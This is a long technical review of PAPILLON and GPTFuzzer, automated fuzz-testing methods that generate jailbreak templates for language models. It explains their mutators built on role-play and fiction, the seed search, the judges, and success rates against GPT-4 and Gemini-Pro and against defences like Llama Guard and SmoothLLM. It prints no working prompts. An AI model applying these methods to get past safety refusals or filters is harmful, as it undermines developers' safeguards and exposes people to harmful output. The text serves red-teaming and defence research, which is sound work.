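# PAPILLON: a fuzz-testing method for finding jailbreaks of language models

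## Jailbreaks, fuzz testing and GPTFuzzer

PAPILLON is an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Xueluan Gong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore developed it with colleagues there and at Wuhan University and Zhejiang University in China. They released a preprint, *Papillon* (2024), in September of that year and presented the finished paper at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer-security conference, in August 2025. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, described an unrelated privacy tool with the same name, developed mainly at Columbia University. In that tool, a small model on the user's own machine consults a stronger commercial model while holding back personal information.

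PAPILLON takes its basic design from an earlier system, GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer adapts fuzz testing, a long-established way of testing ordinary software.

### Jailbreaks and the case for automating the search

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Many jailbreaks combine a harmful question with a template, which is reusable text with a gap for the question. The template often sets up a role or a fictional scene. Vassilev and colleagues give one explanation for why this works, which is that safety training competes with other things a model has learned to do, such as following the user's instructions, and a well-made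 template leads the model to do those instead.

Some attacks need the model's weights. The best-known, GCG, uses gradients (measures of how a small change in the input would alter the output) to build a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely. Outsiders cannot do this to most commercial models because the companies keep the weights private. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts to the target model and read its replies. Gong and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to weights or token probabilities, does not know the target's defences, and has a query budget (a cap on the number of prompts).

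Developers and outside testers, like attackers, look for jailbreaks, but they do it to find failures before release. For years they did most of this work by hand. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *GPTFUZZER* why that scales badly. A template that had worked against a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on the next version. After they added some text at the beginning, it worked on both. Each model update can therefore make a tester's collection out of date, while small variations on the old templates may still work, and there are too many variations to write by hand.

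Jailbreak testing is still needed. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). For some models, though, experts needed more and more time to find them. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

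### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to find out what breaks it. Barton Miller and colleagues introduced it in 1990, and it became a standard way to find bugs and security holes. A fuzzer starts with a pool of inputs, or seeds, which may be random or carefully chosen (seed initialisation). It then picks a seed from the pool (selection), alters it (mutation) and runs the program on the result (execution). If the program crashes, the tester has found a bug. Many fuzzers also add an input to the pool if it caused no crash but made the program run code that no earlier input had reached. The cycle then repeats from selection.

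Two of these steps, mutation and execution, need rethinking when the test target is a language model. Flipping random bits in a file produces a usable test input, but doing the same to a paragraph of English mostly produces gibberish. A language model also does not crash when it gives a harmful answer. It returns fluent text, just as it does when it refuses, so instead of detecting a crash, the fuzzer needs a component called the judge to decide from the reply whether the attack succeeded. Failed attempts provide less information than in software fuzzing, because plain refusals look much alike, whereas an input that breaks nothing in a program may still reach new code.

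### How GPTFuzzer works

Jiahao Yu of Northwestern University and colleagues there and at Ant Group posted GPTFuzzer in 2023. The peer-reviewed version, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), appeared at USENIX Security a year later. In each round, the system picks a template from the seed pool, has a language model rewrite it, fills the gap in the template with a harmful question and sends the result to the target. The system adds the rewritten template to the pool if it succeeds and discards it if it fails.

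The pool starts with 77 human-written templates from an earlier research collection of jailbreaks shared online. Yu and colleagues kept only templates that would accept any question without further editing, and they condensed multi-turn templates into a single message.

GPT-3.5 Turbo does the rewriting, at a setting that makes its output vary from one attempt to the next. It has five operations, or mutators:

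- Generate writes a new template in the style of an old one but with different content.
- Crossover blends two templates.
- Expand adds material at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses the text.
- Rephrase rewords it and keeps the meaning.

Yu and colleagues switched off each mutator in turn. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the best template's success rate fell from 57.8% to between 51.4% (without Expand) and 55.6% (without Rephrase). The full system's result had a standard deviation of about three points over five runs, so the smaller of these drops could be noise.

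The judge is a version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that is good at classifying text. To train it, the team combined each of the 77 templates with 100 questions, sent the resulting 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT, and labelled the replies by hand, which took four researchers about three days. The labelling rules in the 2023 preprint distinguish four kinds of reply. A full refusal counts as a failed attack, and so does a partial refusal, in which the model plays the role but withholds the forbidden content. Partial compliance, where the model supplies the content with warnings, counts as a jailbreak, as does full compliance.

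Yu and colleagues trained the judge on 80% of the replies and tested it on the rest, with no question appearing in both sets. It agreed with the human labels 96.16% of the time, compared with 92.01% for GPT-4 and 71.03% for a simple search for stock refusal phrases. The RoBERTa judge was also faster, taking 37 seconds to label the 1,540 test replies, while GPT-4 took nearly an hour and a half. Speed matters because the search needs a judgment after every query.

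### Choosing the next seed: MCTS-Explore

Some templates are far better starting points than others, so a search that ignores these differences wastes queries. But a search that fixes on an early success keeps producing variants of one template and may never try a better one. To avoid both problems, GPTFuzzer selects templates with MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine.

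The rule arranges the templates as a family tree. The 77 originals sit just below a common root, and each successful mutation hangs below the template it came from. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score:

score = r/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here r is the total reward that the template and its descendants have earned so far, n is the number of times the search has visited the template, N is the number of times it has visited the template's parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the average reward per visit, which favours templates that have done well. The second grows when a template has had few visits compared with its siblings, so it favours templates about which the search knows little. (The preprint's formula has an adjustable constant in front of the second term and n + 1 in place of n under the root, which avoids dividing by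 zero when a template has had no visits.)

Suppose the root has two seeds below it, A and B. In 20 visits, the search has visited A 16 times for a total reward of 8, and B 4 times for a total reward of 1. A's average reward is 0.50 and B's is 0.25. The second term is √(2 ln 20 / 16), or about 0.61, for A and √(2 ln 20 / 4), or about 1.22, for B. The scores are 1.11 for A and 1.47 for B, so the search tries B. If B then fails three times in a row, its score drops to 1.09 while A's rises to 1.13, and the search goes back to A.

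Yu and colleagues added two things to the standard tree search. The standard search descends until it reaches a template with no descendants, so a good template is no longer used as a parent once it has a successful child. GPTFuzzer instead has a 10% chance at each step down of stopping early and mutating the template it has reached. It also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every level in the path from the root, counting the root itself, although the reward for a success never falls below 0.2. A full reward of 1 therefore becomes 0.8 when it comes from mutating one of the original seeds and 0.5 when the path is five levels long. This penalty keeps the search from going ever deeper into a single branch of the tree.

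In a test against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template that MCTS-Explore found worked on 57.8% of the questions. UCB, which uses the same kind of score without a tree, reached 53.8%, and standard tree search reached 50.2%. Picking seeds at random gave 34.3%, and taking them in turn gave 29.2%. Most of the benefit comes from scoring the seeds, and MCTS-Explore's two additions to standard tree search contribute a few points more.

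### What GPTFuzzer achieved

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues collected 100 harmful questions that neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama-2-7B-Chat would answer with any of the 77 templates. GPTFuzzer had up to 500 queries for each question and stopped at the first success. Over five runs, it found a jailbreak for an average of 96.85 of the 100 questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 225 queries per question, and for 90 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with about 345. Each question cost around five or six cents.

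MCTS-Explore may have contributed little to those results. If the search starts afresh for each question and ends at the first success, every reward before the end is zero, so the first term of the score contributes nothing. The rule then just spreads its visits evenly, giving each of the 77 seeds six or seven attempts before the budget runs out. The rewards do affect the search in the second experiment, where GPTFuzzer tried each new template on all 100 questions and used the share of successes as the reward. After 50,000 queries, the best single template worked on 89.2% of the questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 57.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best five together covered 93.1% and 85.0%, respectively.

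All of these figures count replies the judge accepted, and a search that stops at the first positive verdict is unusually vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. The RoBERTa judge wrongly accepted 2.7% of the harmless test replies, a rate that would produce a false alarm after about 37 queries on average. The searches on GPT-3.5 Turbo lasted much longer, so the judge must have made fewer such errors there. But even with one false alarm per 500 refusals, a search of 225 queries would have a 36% chance of ending in a false success if the errors were independent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified replies could misguide the search.

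In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) ran 1,836 altered prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the altered one. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of these, or 6%. Some of the others were rejected because the alteration had changed what the prompt asked for. This is less likely with GPTFuzzer, which inserts the question unchanged. The 6% rate therefore can't be applied to the 2024 results, but it is a good reason to treat them as upper estimates.

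These results also come from old models, so we can't conclude much from them about the models of 2026. GPTFuzzer's templates transferred to several systems that weren't used in the search, including Claude 1 and Google's PaLM 2, where the best five together worked on more than 80% of a new set of questions. They did worst on Gemini 1.0, a commercial Google model that was then very new.

### The weaknesses PAPILLON's authors saw

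Gong and colleagues' first objection to GPTFuzzer was that it relies on human-written seeds. They argue that its success depends heavily on the quality and variety of the starting templates, which somebody has to find. The best evidence for this is in the 2023 preprint, where Yu and colleagues took 46 questions for which no human-written template had worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and ran the search from different sets of seeds. They also ran a longer search from each set of seeds on all 100 questions.

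| Starting seeds | Questions jailbroken (of 46) | Average queries | Success of best five templates after 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 87% |
| Those that had worked on at least one question | 45 | 106 | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 93% |

Bad seeds cut the number of successes by more than half with 500 queries per question, but make almost no difference with a large shared query budget. So the objection is strongest when queries are limited, as they usually are for someone paying for access to a commercial model.

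Another complaint about GPTFuzzer was the length of its prompts. Gong and colleagues ran it against GPT-4 on ten questions and found that its prompts averaged 534 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Reaching a 30% success rate took 44.6 queries on average and cost about $22.55. Ten questions is a very small sample, and 30% of it is only three jailbreaks, but longer prompts do cost more, because providers charge by length. Gong and colleagues add that a very long prompt is more likely to attract attention.

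Their last criticism is that the mutators change the template without using the question that will go into it. Gong and colleagues argue that many of the resulting variations are redundant or useless for that question. The methods differ here partly because Yu and colleagues wanted templates that would work on many questions, and a template closely fitted to one question is less likely to do that.

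Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their GPTFuzzer preprint that templates derived from human-written ones tend to share the same expressions and structure. They propose three changes, all of which PAPILLON makes: having a language model write the first templates, giving that model the context of the question, and storing successful templates so that later searches don't have to start from scratch.

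## How PAPILLON searches for prompts

PAPILLON keeps GPTFuzzer's basic loop and, by default, its MCTS-Explore rule for picking templates. Gong and colleagues changed where the templates come from, how the helper model writes them and the criterion for success. They tested these changes with ablations, running the system without one part and comparing the results.

### Two stages and a shared pool

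In an example with GPT-4 as the target model and a set of 50 harmful questions, PAPILLON begins with one question and an empty seed pool, so it has no templates to mutate. In the first stage, the helper model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) therefore writes a new template for the question. PAPILLON inserts the question into the template, sends the result to GPT-4 and passes the reply to the judge. If the judge accepts the reply, PAPILLON adds the template to the pool and moves on to the next question. Otherwise, the helper model writes another template. The first stage allows about 10 attempts per question, although the paper also mentions five as an example.

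If all 10 attempts fail, PAPILLON sets the question aside and gives each of the other questions 10 attempts. Some of these succeed, so the second stage begins with a pool of templates that have each worked on GPT-4 at least once. The unsolved question then gets the remaining 90 queries of its 100-query budget. The helper model can now adapt a stored template to the question as well as write new ones. A success ends the search for this question and adds another template to the pool for later questions to use. If all 90 queries fail, the question counts as a failure.

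A hard question therefore benefits from templates that worked on easier ones. A single question tested alone has no such templates to draw on, because the pool is still empty if the first stage fails.

According to the text, a question solved in the first stage skips the second, but the printed pseudocode doesn't quite match. The line that lists a question for the second stage sits inside the loop over attempts, so a question goes on the list after one failed attempt and stays there even if the next attempt succeeds. Following the pseudocode literally would waste queries on questions already solved. This is probably a slip in the pseudocode. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, ran PAPILLON on a different model and reported that it stopped working on a question after the first success.

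Adding the first stage raised PAPILLON's success rate on GPT-4 from 74% to 80%, a difference of three questions out of 50. The gains were larger on Llama-2-7B-Chat (from 46% to 58%) and Google's Gemini-Pro (from 72% to 82%). The average number of queries on GPT-4 also rose, from about 20 to 27, partly because the average covers only questions where the attack succeeded, so succeeding on a few more hard ones raises it.

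Some of these differences could be chance. Gong and colleagues also varied the query budget, and those results give a rough idea of how much success rates vary between runs. Extra queries can't undo a success, yet the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 80% with a budget of 100 queries to 76% with 125, and on Gemini-Pro it fell from 82% with 100 to 68% with 150. The 82% is also the full system's figure in the other Gemini-Pro ablations, so if that run was lucky, every component looks more useful on that model than it is. But the evidence for the first stage is stronger than the GPT-4 result alone, because success rose on four of the seven models tested and fell on none.

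### The three mutators

PAPILLON replaces GPTFuzzer's five mutators with three, all of which use the harmful question:

- Role-play writes a new template built around a character for the target model to play.
- Contextualization writes a new template built around a fictional setting.
- Expand takes a template that has already worked and adds a short opening written for the new question.

All three produce templates with a placeholder for the question, so a template written for one question can be tried on another. PAPILLON can use Expand only in the second stage, when it has templates to adapt.

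GPTFuzzer's Expand also adds text at the beginning of a template, because Yu and colleagues had found that language models often failed to follow instructions to insert new material inside it. In PAPILLON, however, the added text relates to the question, which helps to fit an old template to a new subject.

In the ablation, Gong and colleagues started with Role-play and added the other mutators one at a time. Role-play alone scored lowest on the four models below. On the other three, it reached at least 84%.

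| Target model | Role-play only | With Contextualization | With Expand as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 54% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24% | 50% | 58% |

On GPT-4, adding Expand let PAPILLON succeed on 17 more questions, too many to attribute to chance, and cut the average number of queries from 47 to 27. Contextualization helped it succeed on six more GPT-4 questions, which is less convincing evidence, but more than doubled the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

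Expand's 34-point gain on GPT-4 shows the value of reusing successful templates at least as much as the value of adding an opening to them. Role-play and Contextualization work from the question alone, and only Expand uses a stored template. Removing Expand therefore also makes the seed pool and the rule for choosing from it useless. Separating the two effects would require replacing Expand with another mutator that works on stored templates, such as one that rephrases them. Gong and colleagues suggest rephrasing as a future addition but don't report a test of it.

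### Why the length limit applies during writing

Long prompts cost more and may attract attention, so PAPILLON limits the length of its templates. It sets the helper model's output to stop after 200 tokens for Role-play and Contextualization, and after 100 additional tokens for Expand.

An alternative would be to write long templates and compress them afterwards. Gong and colleagues tried deleting unnecessary words and replacing others with shorter equivalents, but the success rate often fell. They also looked at more sophisticated compression methods such as LongLLMLingua, which try to shorten a prompt without changing the model's response to it. They describe the aim as finding the compressed prompt x̃ that minimises

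D(y, ỹ) + λ‖x̃‖₀

Here y is the model's output for the original prompt, ỹ is its output for the compressed one, and D measures the difference between them. The second term penalizes the length of the compressed prompt, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Even with these methods, some jailbreaks stopped working after compression.

Limiting template length from the start avoids this problem because PAPILLON tests the short version and adds a template to the pool only if it works at that length.

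The effect of prompt length depends on the target model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate rose steadily from 60% with a limit of 50 tokens to 94% with 250, then fell to 88% with 300. On GPT-4, it rose from 36% to 78% between 50 and 100 tokens, then varied between 66% and 80% with no clear trend. Gong and colleagues conclude that longer prompts work better, but for GPT-4 their results support this only up to about 100 tokens.

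### The two-level judge

A reply can contain harmful material without answering the question. If the template sets up a story about a criminal, for example, the target may write a violent scene unrelated to the attacker's question. GPTFuzzer's judge evaluates only the reply, so it may accept such a scene. PAPILLON therefore adds a second check.

A version of RoBERTa first screens each reply for harmful content. If it flags a reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores that reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it amounts to a jailbreak, taking into account whether it answers the question. Running RoBERTa first saves money because most failed attempts never reach the paid model.

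Gong and colleagues chose the pass mark by reading replies with different scores. Replies scoring 4 or more contained harmful content, but those below 7 were sometimes only weakly related to the question. Most replies scoring 8 or more were both harmful and relevant, so the researchers set the pass mark at 8. According to an appendix, the score must be greater than 8, which would exclude replies scoring exactly 8, but Martignago and colleagues describe the pass mark as 8 or above.

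Adding the second check to RoBERTa raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 40% to 80%. The stricter judging produces more successes because the finished attacks are assessed again after the search. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 for this final assessment, which included checking whether each reply was relevant to the question. When RoBERTa accepts a harmful but irrelevant reply, the search stops, the final assessment rejects the result, and the question counts as a failure even though most of its budget may be unused. The second check lets the search continue until it finds a reply that answers the question. It also keeps templates that produce irrelevant replies out of the pool, where they could misdirect later searches.

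If this explanation is right, successful searches should tend to take longer with both checks. They did on five of the seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the average number of queries rose from 15 to 23. On GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, the average hardly changed. Some of the gain may also come from using two OpenAI models that judge relevance similarly, one inside the search and one to assess the results.

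As a more independent check, thirty volunteers judged whether prompts generated by PAPILLON were real jailbreaks. They confirmed all 166 prompts that had scored 8 or more, including 139 with a perfect 10, so the true share of false successes is probably below about 2% if the sample was representative and the volunteers judged carefully.

The volunteers' check provides little evidence about successes that the judge missed. The sample included only three prompts with a score below 8, all of them 7s, and the volunteers confirmed two as jailbreaks. That suggests the pass mark rejects some real jailbreaks, but three cases are far too few to estimate how many. RoBERTa can also reject a real jailbreak before GPT-3.5 Turbo scores it. It caught 94% of real jailbreaks in Yu and colleagues' own validation, but those were ChatGPT's replies to human-written templates, and it may do worse on other material.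 It also processes at most 512 tokens, so harmful content further down a long reply doesn't affect its classification.

Missed successes make PAPILLON's reported success rates too low, if anything. They matter more to a developer using PAPILLON to test a model, who could conclude that a question is safe when the model has already answered it.

### Does PAPILLON do without human-written templates?

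Gong and colleagues present starting with an empty seed pool as one of the main advances over GPTFuzzer. The claim is correct in the narrow sense that nobody has to collect templates before a search, and the pool contains only templates that the helper model wrote and that worked on the current target. This is useful because GPTFuzzer depended heavily on good seeds when queries were limited.

But the mutators depend on human knowledge of what works. Their instructions direct the helper model towards role-play and fictional settings, which people writing jailbreaks by hand had already found effective. The researchers have in effect replaced a library of 77 examples with a few general instructions. Gong and colleagues contrast their mutators with earlier ones that took manual effort to design, but they had to design the instructions for the new ones too. If developers trained their models to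 resist fictional framing in general, someone would probably have to write new instructions, just as GPTFuzzer's users would have to find new seeds.

Human-written templates also influence PAPILLON through its judge. According to the notes Gong and colleagues published with their code, the judge's RoBERTa model comes from GPTFuzzer, and Yu and colleagues had trained it on replies to the 77 templates. The paper assumes that the attacker has access to public prompts, which may help to train the judge, and it rules out existing jailbreaks only as seeds. PAPILLON can therefore start a search without human-written templates, although they were used in its development.

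The helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is safety-trained, yet it writes templates that get other models to give harmful answers. Gong and colleagues point out that such templates don't necessarily look malicious, and they call for alignment research on the problem.

### What the authors released

Gong and colleagues published PAPILLON's code in January 2025, seven months before the conference. The package includes three sets of harmful questions, a script to run the attack and another to calculate the success rate and average number of queries. The researchers wanted others to be able to reproduce the results and hoped developers would use the tool to find and fix weaknesses in their models.

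Gong and colleagues withheld the successful jailbreak prompts and the harmful replies to prevent misuse. They kept this material in a restricted environment during the experiments and say they will share it only with verified researchers, after reviewing each request. They also acknowledge that attackers could use PAPILLON itself or adapt it to models that generate images.

Withholding the prompts keeps people from copying a working one, but it offers only limited protection when the code is public, because anyone with access to the necessary models can run the search and generate new prompts. Outsiders can also use the public code to test PAPILLON on newer models.

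## The authors' tests of success, cost and stealth

Gong and colleagues ran their main tests on seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. Four are open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Baichuan2-7B and Guanaco-7B. The other three are commercial: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro.

The questions come from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Gong and colleagues used a subset of unstated size. All 36 success rates in the main comparison are even percentages and the lowest is 2%, which is what 50 questions would produce. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) used a 50-question AdvBench subset from earlier jailbreak research, and this may be the same subset.

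Each attack had up to 100 queries per question. PAPILLON had five rivals:

- GPTFuzzer.
- PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies.
- TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several rewrites at once and dropping unpromising ones before they reach the target.
- AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm and needs the target's token probabilities.
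- GCG, the gradient-based attack.

AutoDAN and GCG need access to the model's internals, so the researchers could run them only on the four open models.

Gong and colleagues don't make clear which judge finally decided whether an attack had succeeded. Their main text names GPT-4 as the final scorer, but an appendix defines success as passing PAPILLON's own two-level judge. Using that judge would favour PAPILLON, because its search stops only when the judge accepts a reply, while a rival method may stop at a reply that the judge would reject.

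### Success rates

| Target model | PAPILLON | GPTFuzzer | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 90% | 72% (PAIR) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 38% | 52% (TAP) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 40% | 58% (GCG) |
| Guanaco-7B | 98% | 18% | 48% (TAP) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% | 52% (PAIR) |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 22% | 12% (PAIR) |
| Gemini-Pro | 82% | 10% | 12% (PAIR) |

PAPILLON came first on every model. In the abstract, Gong and colleagues say it beat existing methods by more than 60% on the commercial models. In percentage points, its lead over the best rival exceeds 60 only on Gemini-Pro, where it is 70. The lead is 58 points on GPT-4 and 2 points, or one question, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAPILLON beat TAP by three questions.

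Leads that small could easily be due to chance. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, and the search itself is random. The figures for Gemini-Pro are especially inconsistent. Its success rate is 74% in the abstract and one version of the main table, 82% in the latest version, and 100% in a remark elsewhere in the paper. Success on Gemini-Pro fell by 14 points in the test with a larger query budget, and rose to 96% when Gong and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per question in the first stage instead of 10.

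Variation of this size can't explain the gaps on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, but part of them might exist because the rival methods performed worse than they could have. TAP succeeded on only 6% of the questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo in this comparison. Schwartz and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-3.5 with their own 50 AdvBench questions and reached 78%, with an average of 26 queries. They used Vicuna-13B to write the prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for all the methods. TAP's instructions may suit one of these models better than the other.

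Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, also got much better results from the rivals on GPT-4: 80% for PAIR, 71% for TAP and 41% for GPTFuzzer. Their 160 questions were easier, since GPT-4 answered 38% of them without a jailbreak. That may explain why all three scores were higher, but not why PAIR and TAP beat GPTFuzzer, the reverse of what Gong and colleagues found. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a 2026 paper on attack and defence testing, notes that results from jailbreak studies are hard to compare because the studies often differ in their query budgets and selection criteria. PAPILLON's 80% on GPT-4 is therefore better supported than its 58-point lead.

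Gong and colleagues also ran PAPILLON, but not the competing methods, on four larger open models. It succeeded on every question for Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B, and on 64% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the newest model they tested. Llama-2-70B was much easier to jailbreak than Llama-2-7B, so larger models aren't necessarily safer.

### What a successful jailbreak costs

Gong and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency by the average number of queries it makes, counting only the questions on which it succeeds. This can make a bad attack look efficient. On GPT-4, TAP had the lowest average of any method, 6 queries, but its success rate was 2%, so that average comes from one question and leaves out the queries TAP made on the other 49.

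A fairer measure divides all the queries by the number of successes. The paper doesn't report this, but it can be calculated from the published figures if each failed question used the full budget of 100:

queries per success = AQ + 100 × (1 − ASR) / ASR

AQ is the average number of queries for successful questions, and ASR is the attack success rate. On GPT-4, PAPILLON succeeded on 40 questions with an AQ of 27.2, which makes 1,088 queries. Its 10 failures used another 1,000, so the total of 2,088 comes to about 52 queries per success. GPTFuzzer had 11 successes and 39 failures, so it used about 374 queries per success, even though its published AQ is lower than PAPILLON's.

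| Target model | Average queries, PAPILLON | Average queries, GPTFuzzer | Queries per success, PAPILLON | Queries per success, GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 20 | 52 | 374 |
| Gemini-Pro | 19 | 33 | 41 | 933 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 20 | 29 | 34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37 | 23 | 110 | 186 |

The figures for GPTFuzzer may be too high. If it used its normal RoBERTa judge, some of its failed searches probably stopped before 100 queries, at replies that its judge accepted but the final scorer rejected. But even if every failure on GPT-4 had ended after 20 queries, GPTFuzzer would still have used about 90 queries per success.

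None of these figures include PAPILLON's calls to its helper model and its GPT-3.5 Turbo judge. An attacker with a suitable graphics card can avoid paying for the helper by running a model such as Vicuna-7B or Guanaco-7B. When Gong and colleagues used these two as the helper instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAPILLON still succeeded on 80% of the questions for GPT-4, with averages of 31 and 29 queries respectively.

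### Transfer between models

An attacker could save most of the remaining cost by searching for prompts on a free model and then using them on a commercial one. Gong and colleagues tested this by taking the prompts found on each of the seven models and trying them on the other six. Prompts from other models succeeded on only 6% to 16% of the questions against GPT-4, and on 2% to 12% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

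Prompts transferred much better in the other direction. Those found on GPT-4 succeeded on 78% of the questions for Baichuan2-7B, 76% for Vicuna-7B and 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These percentages seem to cover all 50 questions, including the 10 for which PAPILLON had found no prompt on GPT-4. If so, 39 of the 40 successful prompts also worked on Baichuan2-7B, and 33 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only 5 of the 45 prompts found on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on GPT-4. An attacker targeting GPT-4 therefore had to search on GPT-4 itself, which costs money and gives OpenAI a chance to notice.

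The prompts did better against LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. The researchers printed successful templates on a white background and supplied the harmful question as text. Between 62% and 76% of the attacks worked, depending on the size of LLaVA and the model on which PAPILLON had found the template.

### Natural wording and short prompts

Gong and colleagues use "stealthy" to describe three different properties of PAPILLON's prompts: they read naturally, they are short, and they get past defences.

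They measure the first with perplexity. For a text of N words, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each word after reading the words before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all N words. A perplexity of 35 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely words. PAPILLON's prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average perplexity of 34.61, well below the average threshold of 58.83 at which a filter would reject them.

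A perplexity filter is fairly easy to pass. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak detectors, that these filters work only against attacks like GCG, which add unreadable strings. Attacks that use a language model to write ordinary English, including GPTFuzzer, should usually pass.

Thirty volunteers also rated 50 PAPILLON prompts and 50 human-written ones from the GPTFuzzer collection on a scale from 1 to 5. PAPILLON's prompts averaged 4.60 for naturalness, against 3.66 for the human-written ones. They also scored higher for interpretability (4.64 against 3.98), meaning that the volunteers could more easily see why the prompts worked. Interpretability is an odd goal for a stealthy attack, since a moderator who read the prompt would presumably also see why it worked.

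PAPILLON's prompts are much shorter than GPTFuzzer's, but they aren't unusually short for an automated attack. PAPILLON's default limit for a new template is 200 tokens, while PAIR's prompts averaged only 68 tokens in a ten-question test on GPT-4. With a limit of 50 tokens, PAPILLON still succeeded on 98% of the questions for Baichuan2-7B, but on only 46% for Gemini-Pro.

### Success against defences

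Gong and colleagues tested three defences separately and in two combinations:

- The perplexity filter rejects prompts on the basis of their perplexity and length.
- SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and lets the majority of the model's replies decide the outcome. Here it made ten copies and altered 20% of the characters.
- Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

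| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | Perplexity filter + SmoothLLM | SmoothLLM + Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Guanaco-7B | 98% | 88% | 98% | 96% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 80% | 70% | 64% | 80% | 58% |
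| GPT-4 | 80% | 80% | 78% | 64% | 80% | 52% |
| Gemini-Pro | 82% | 72% | 58% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The defences made little difference on the open models, where the success rate fell by at most 14 points. Gong and colleagues conclude that PAPILLON resists current defences, and they describe the drop under SmoothLLM as slight. That is fair for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini-Pro, where the rate fell by 20 and 24 points. SmoothLLM and Llama Guard together reduced the success rate from 80% to 52% on GPT-4 and from 90% to 58% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Defences that were freely available at the time therefore stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on these two models, though an attack that still works half the time is a serious problem for a developer.

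SmoothLLM's effect is surprising, because altering characters should do little to a prompt that works through its meaning. Perhaps the altered text made the story harder to follow, or the majority vote removed jailbreaks that worked only some of the time. Random variation probably contributed too. Adding a perplexity filter shouldn't help the attacker, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo the attack succeeded more often against SmoothLLM with the filter (80%) than without it (70%).

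These tests don't show that PAPILLON is stealthier than its rivals, because Gong and colleagues report results under defences only for PAPILLON. They also don't report how many harmless prompts each defence blocked, which matters because a filter can stop any attack if its users tolerate enough false alarms.

### Which prompts detectors catch

Two studies from 2025 compared attacks under the same defences. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks against eight defences, first one at a time and then all together. The table gives average success rates over the models they tested (nine for most attacks, but only the five open models for GCG).

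| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 58% | 40% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 46% | 33% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 50% | 38% | 59% | 19% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 38% | 17% | 12% | 2% |

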